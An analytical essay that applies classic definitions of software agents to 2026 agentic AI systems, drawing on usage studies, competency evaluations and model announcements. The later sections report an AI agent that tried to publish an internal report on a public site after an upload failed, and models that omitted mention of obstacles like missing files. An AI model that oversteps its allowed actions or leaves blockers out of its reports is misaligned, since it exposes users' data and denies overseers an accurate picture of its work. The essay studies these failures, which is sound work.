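The weak notion is still in use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on Wooldridge and Jennings for the four defining characteristics of an agentic system. The paper examines whether existing methods can test systems like Agent Network, which the United States Department of War launched in June 2026. Agent Network is to use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

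Richard and colleagues adapt the wording of the older definitions to present-day systems. Reactivity now includes responding to circumstances that nobody anticipated. Pro-activeness means that an operator supplies an objective without specifying how to achieve it, which settles the dispute about prompts by definition. Social ability includes giving tasks to further copies of the system and communicating in "a formal language", although they later describe the copies as exchanging ordinary prose. If they applied their definition strictly, many of the systems they discuss would lack social ability.

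The four characteristics serve mainly as an introduction. Richard and colleagues base their analysis on seven more specific properties, such as an open-ended range of actions and memory that persists between sessions. They compared these properties with 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the properties weaken eight assumptions behind the tests. For example, testers normally assume that the system in service is the one that passed the test, but an agent with persistent memory keeps changing. Memory is not part of the weak notion and is closer to learning, which Nwana had added.

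### Would Nwana have called them smart agents?

Nwana's smart agent combines autonomy, cooperation and learning. A coding agent that works unattended and divides a job among several copies of itself is autonomous and cooperative, at least by the modest standard that Nwana applied to other programs. Whether it learns depends on which of three processes counts as learning.

| | What changes | Who makes the change | How long it lasts |
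|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a task | The text in the context window | The agent, as it works | Until the text is gone |
| Stored memory | Notes kept outside the model | The agent or its user | Until someone deletes them |
| Retraining | The model itself | Usually the developer | Until the next version |

Bădică and colleagues illustrate the first process with a false statement. If a user tells a model that Costin Bădică is the new head of Google and asks for a welcome e-mail, the model will use that claim in the e-mail. It won't use the claim with the next user, because the model itself hasn't changed. Within those limits, learning can be fast. In the announcement of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a model to explore unfamiliar environments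 and work out what to do.

That is learning, but Nwana probably also meant that an agent should retain what it learns. He would hardly have been satisfied with a mail assistant that had to relearn its user's habits every day.

Stored memory is a better candidate for learning. InfoQ (2026) reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes when its context window fills up and search the earlier windows. Other agents keep notes from one session to the next. These notes closely resemble the stored cases of Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk. Nwana counted such programs as learning, so it would be inconsistent to exclude an agent that consults its notes. But notes guarantee only that the agent changes, not that it improves. An agent that records a wrong explanation for a failed test may repeat the mistake more confidently next time.

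Retraining can change far more. OpenAI attributes improvements in Astra's alignment over GPT-5.6 Sol to work throughout training, from the initial data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's staff made these changes, and from a programmer's point of view one model replaced another. Kenton and colleagues could treat the model and its training process together as the thing that learns, but Nwana's test is about an agent that learns while it works.

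A coding agent with stored notes and several cooperating copies qualifies as a smart agent if a modest amount of each of Nwana's three attributes (autonomy, learning and cooperation) is enough. Lashkari and colleagues' 1994 mail agents also qualify by that standard. Coding agents still fall short of Nwana's ideal, which is to do all three equally well, because learning is their weakest attribute.

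*Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) reserves "agentic AI" for systems with autonomy, goals, perception, coordination between agents, and learning. This list includes all three of Nwana's attributes, so the paper's distinction between an "AI agent" and "agentic AI" is roughly his distinction between an agent and a smart agent.

### How much authority do users grant?

Croft's definition requires delegacy, competency and amenability, and there is now evidence about each. The best figures on delegacy come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the February 2026 study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts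 working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

Croft imagined a user who launches an agent and forgets about it. Most use of Claude Code isn't like that, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Formal approval is a poor measure of how much authority a user keeps. By August 2026, Anthropic had found that users approved 97% of requests to take a single action but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed. They apparently thought about the plans and approved single actions with little thought. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused it. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects,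 which may have made them careless. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic then made the automated check the default for many users. It allows safe actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Users can choose another setting, but those who accept the default give the agent authority within limits that Anthropic set. Croft's definition mentions only the client's authorization. The February study describes this arrangement better, because it treats an agent's autonomy as something the model, the user and the product construct together.

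These figures all come from one company's products, mostly for programming, where people can test the results. Other agents may have more freedom. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents, built with a system called OpenClaw, that can install software, run any command and change their own settings. It rates their actions at level 4 on a scale of autonomy but their understanding at only level 2, which in Croft's terms means that their delegacy exceeds their competency.

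### Competency on an employer's own tasks

Croft defines competency by the task, so general test scores are weak evidence of it. Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI, instead tried models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. They judged the models' work by the standards they apply to human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

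*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both leaders. None met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

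These results don't show that the models lack competency in Croft's sense. They are competent agents for a client who needs a contractor's analysis of a data centre, but not for one who wants an employee's research plan. The tasks come from a single employer, and other workplaces' requirements may be easier or harder to meet.

### Amenability when something gets in the way

Claude Code shows some amenability by asking questions. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

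Obstacles are a harder test, because Croft's term covers both adapting to an obstacle and telling the client about it. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. Claude had adapted its behaviour in pursuit of the task, as Croft's definition requires, but in a way the client would almost certainly have forbidden.

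An agent can also work around an obstacle, or give up on part of a task, without mentioning it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. This weakens the client's control, because a client who doesn't know a file was missing has no reason to supply it or doubt the result.

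OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. The models could therefore be corrected in plain language, whereas Croft expected that someone would have to modify a simple agent's program. But OpenAI made this correction in Codex, so people who use the same models through other software may have to write such instructions themselves, and they will do so only if they know that the models leave things out.
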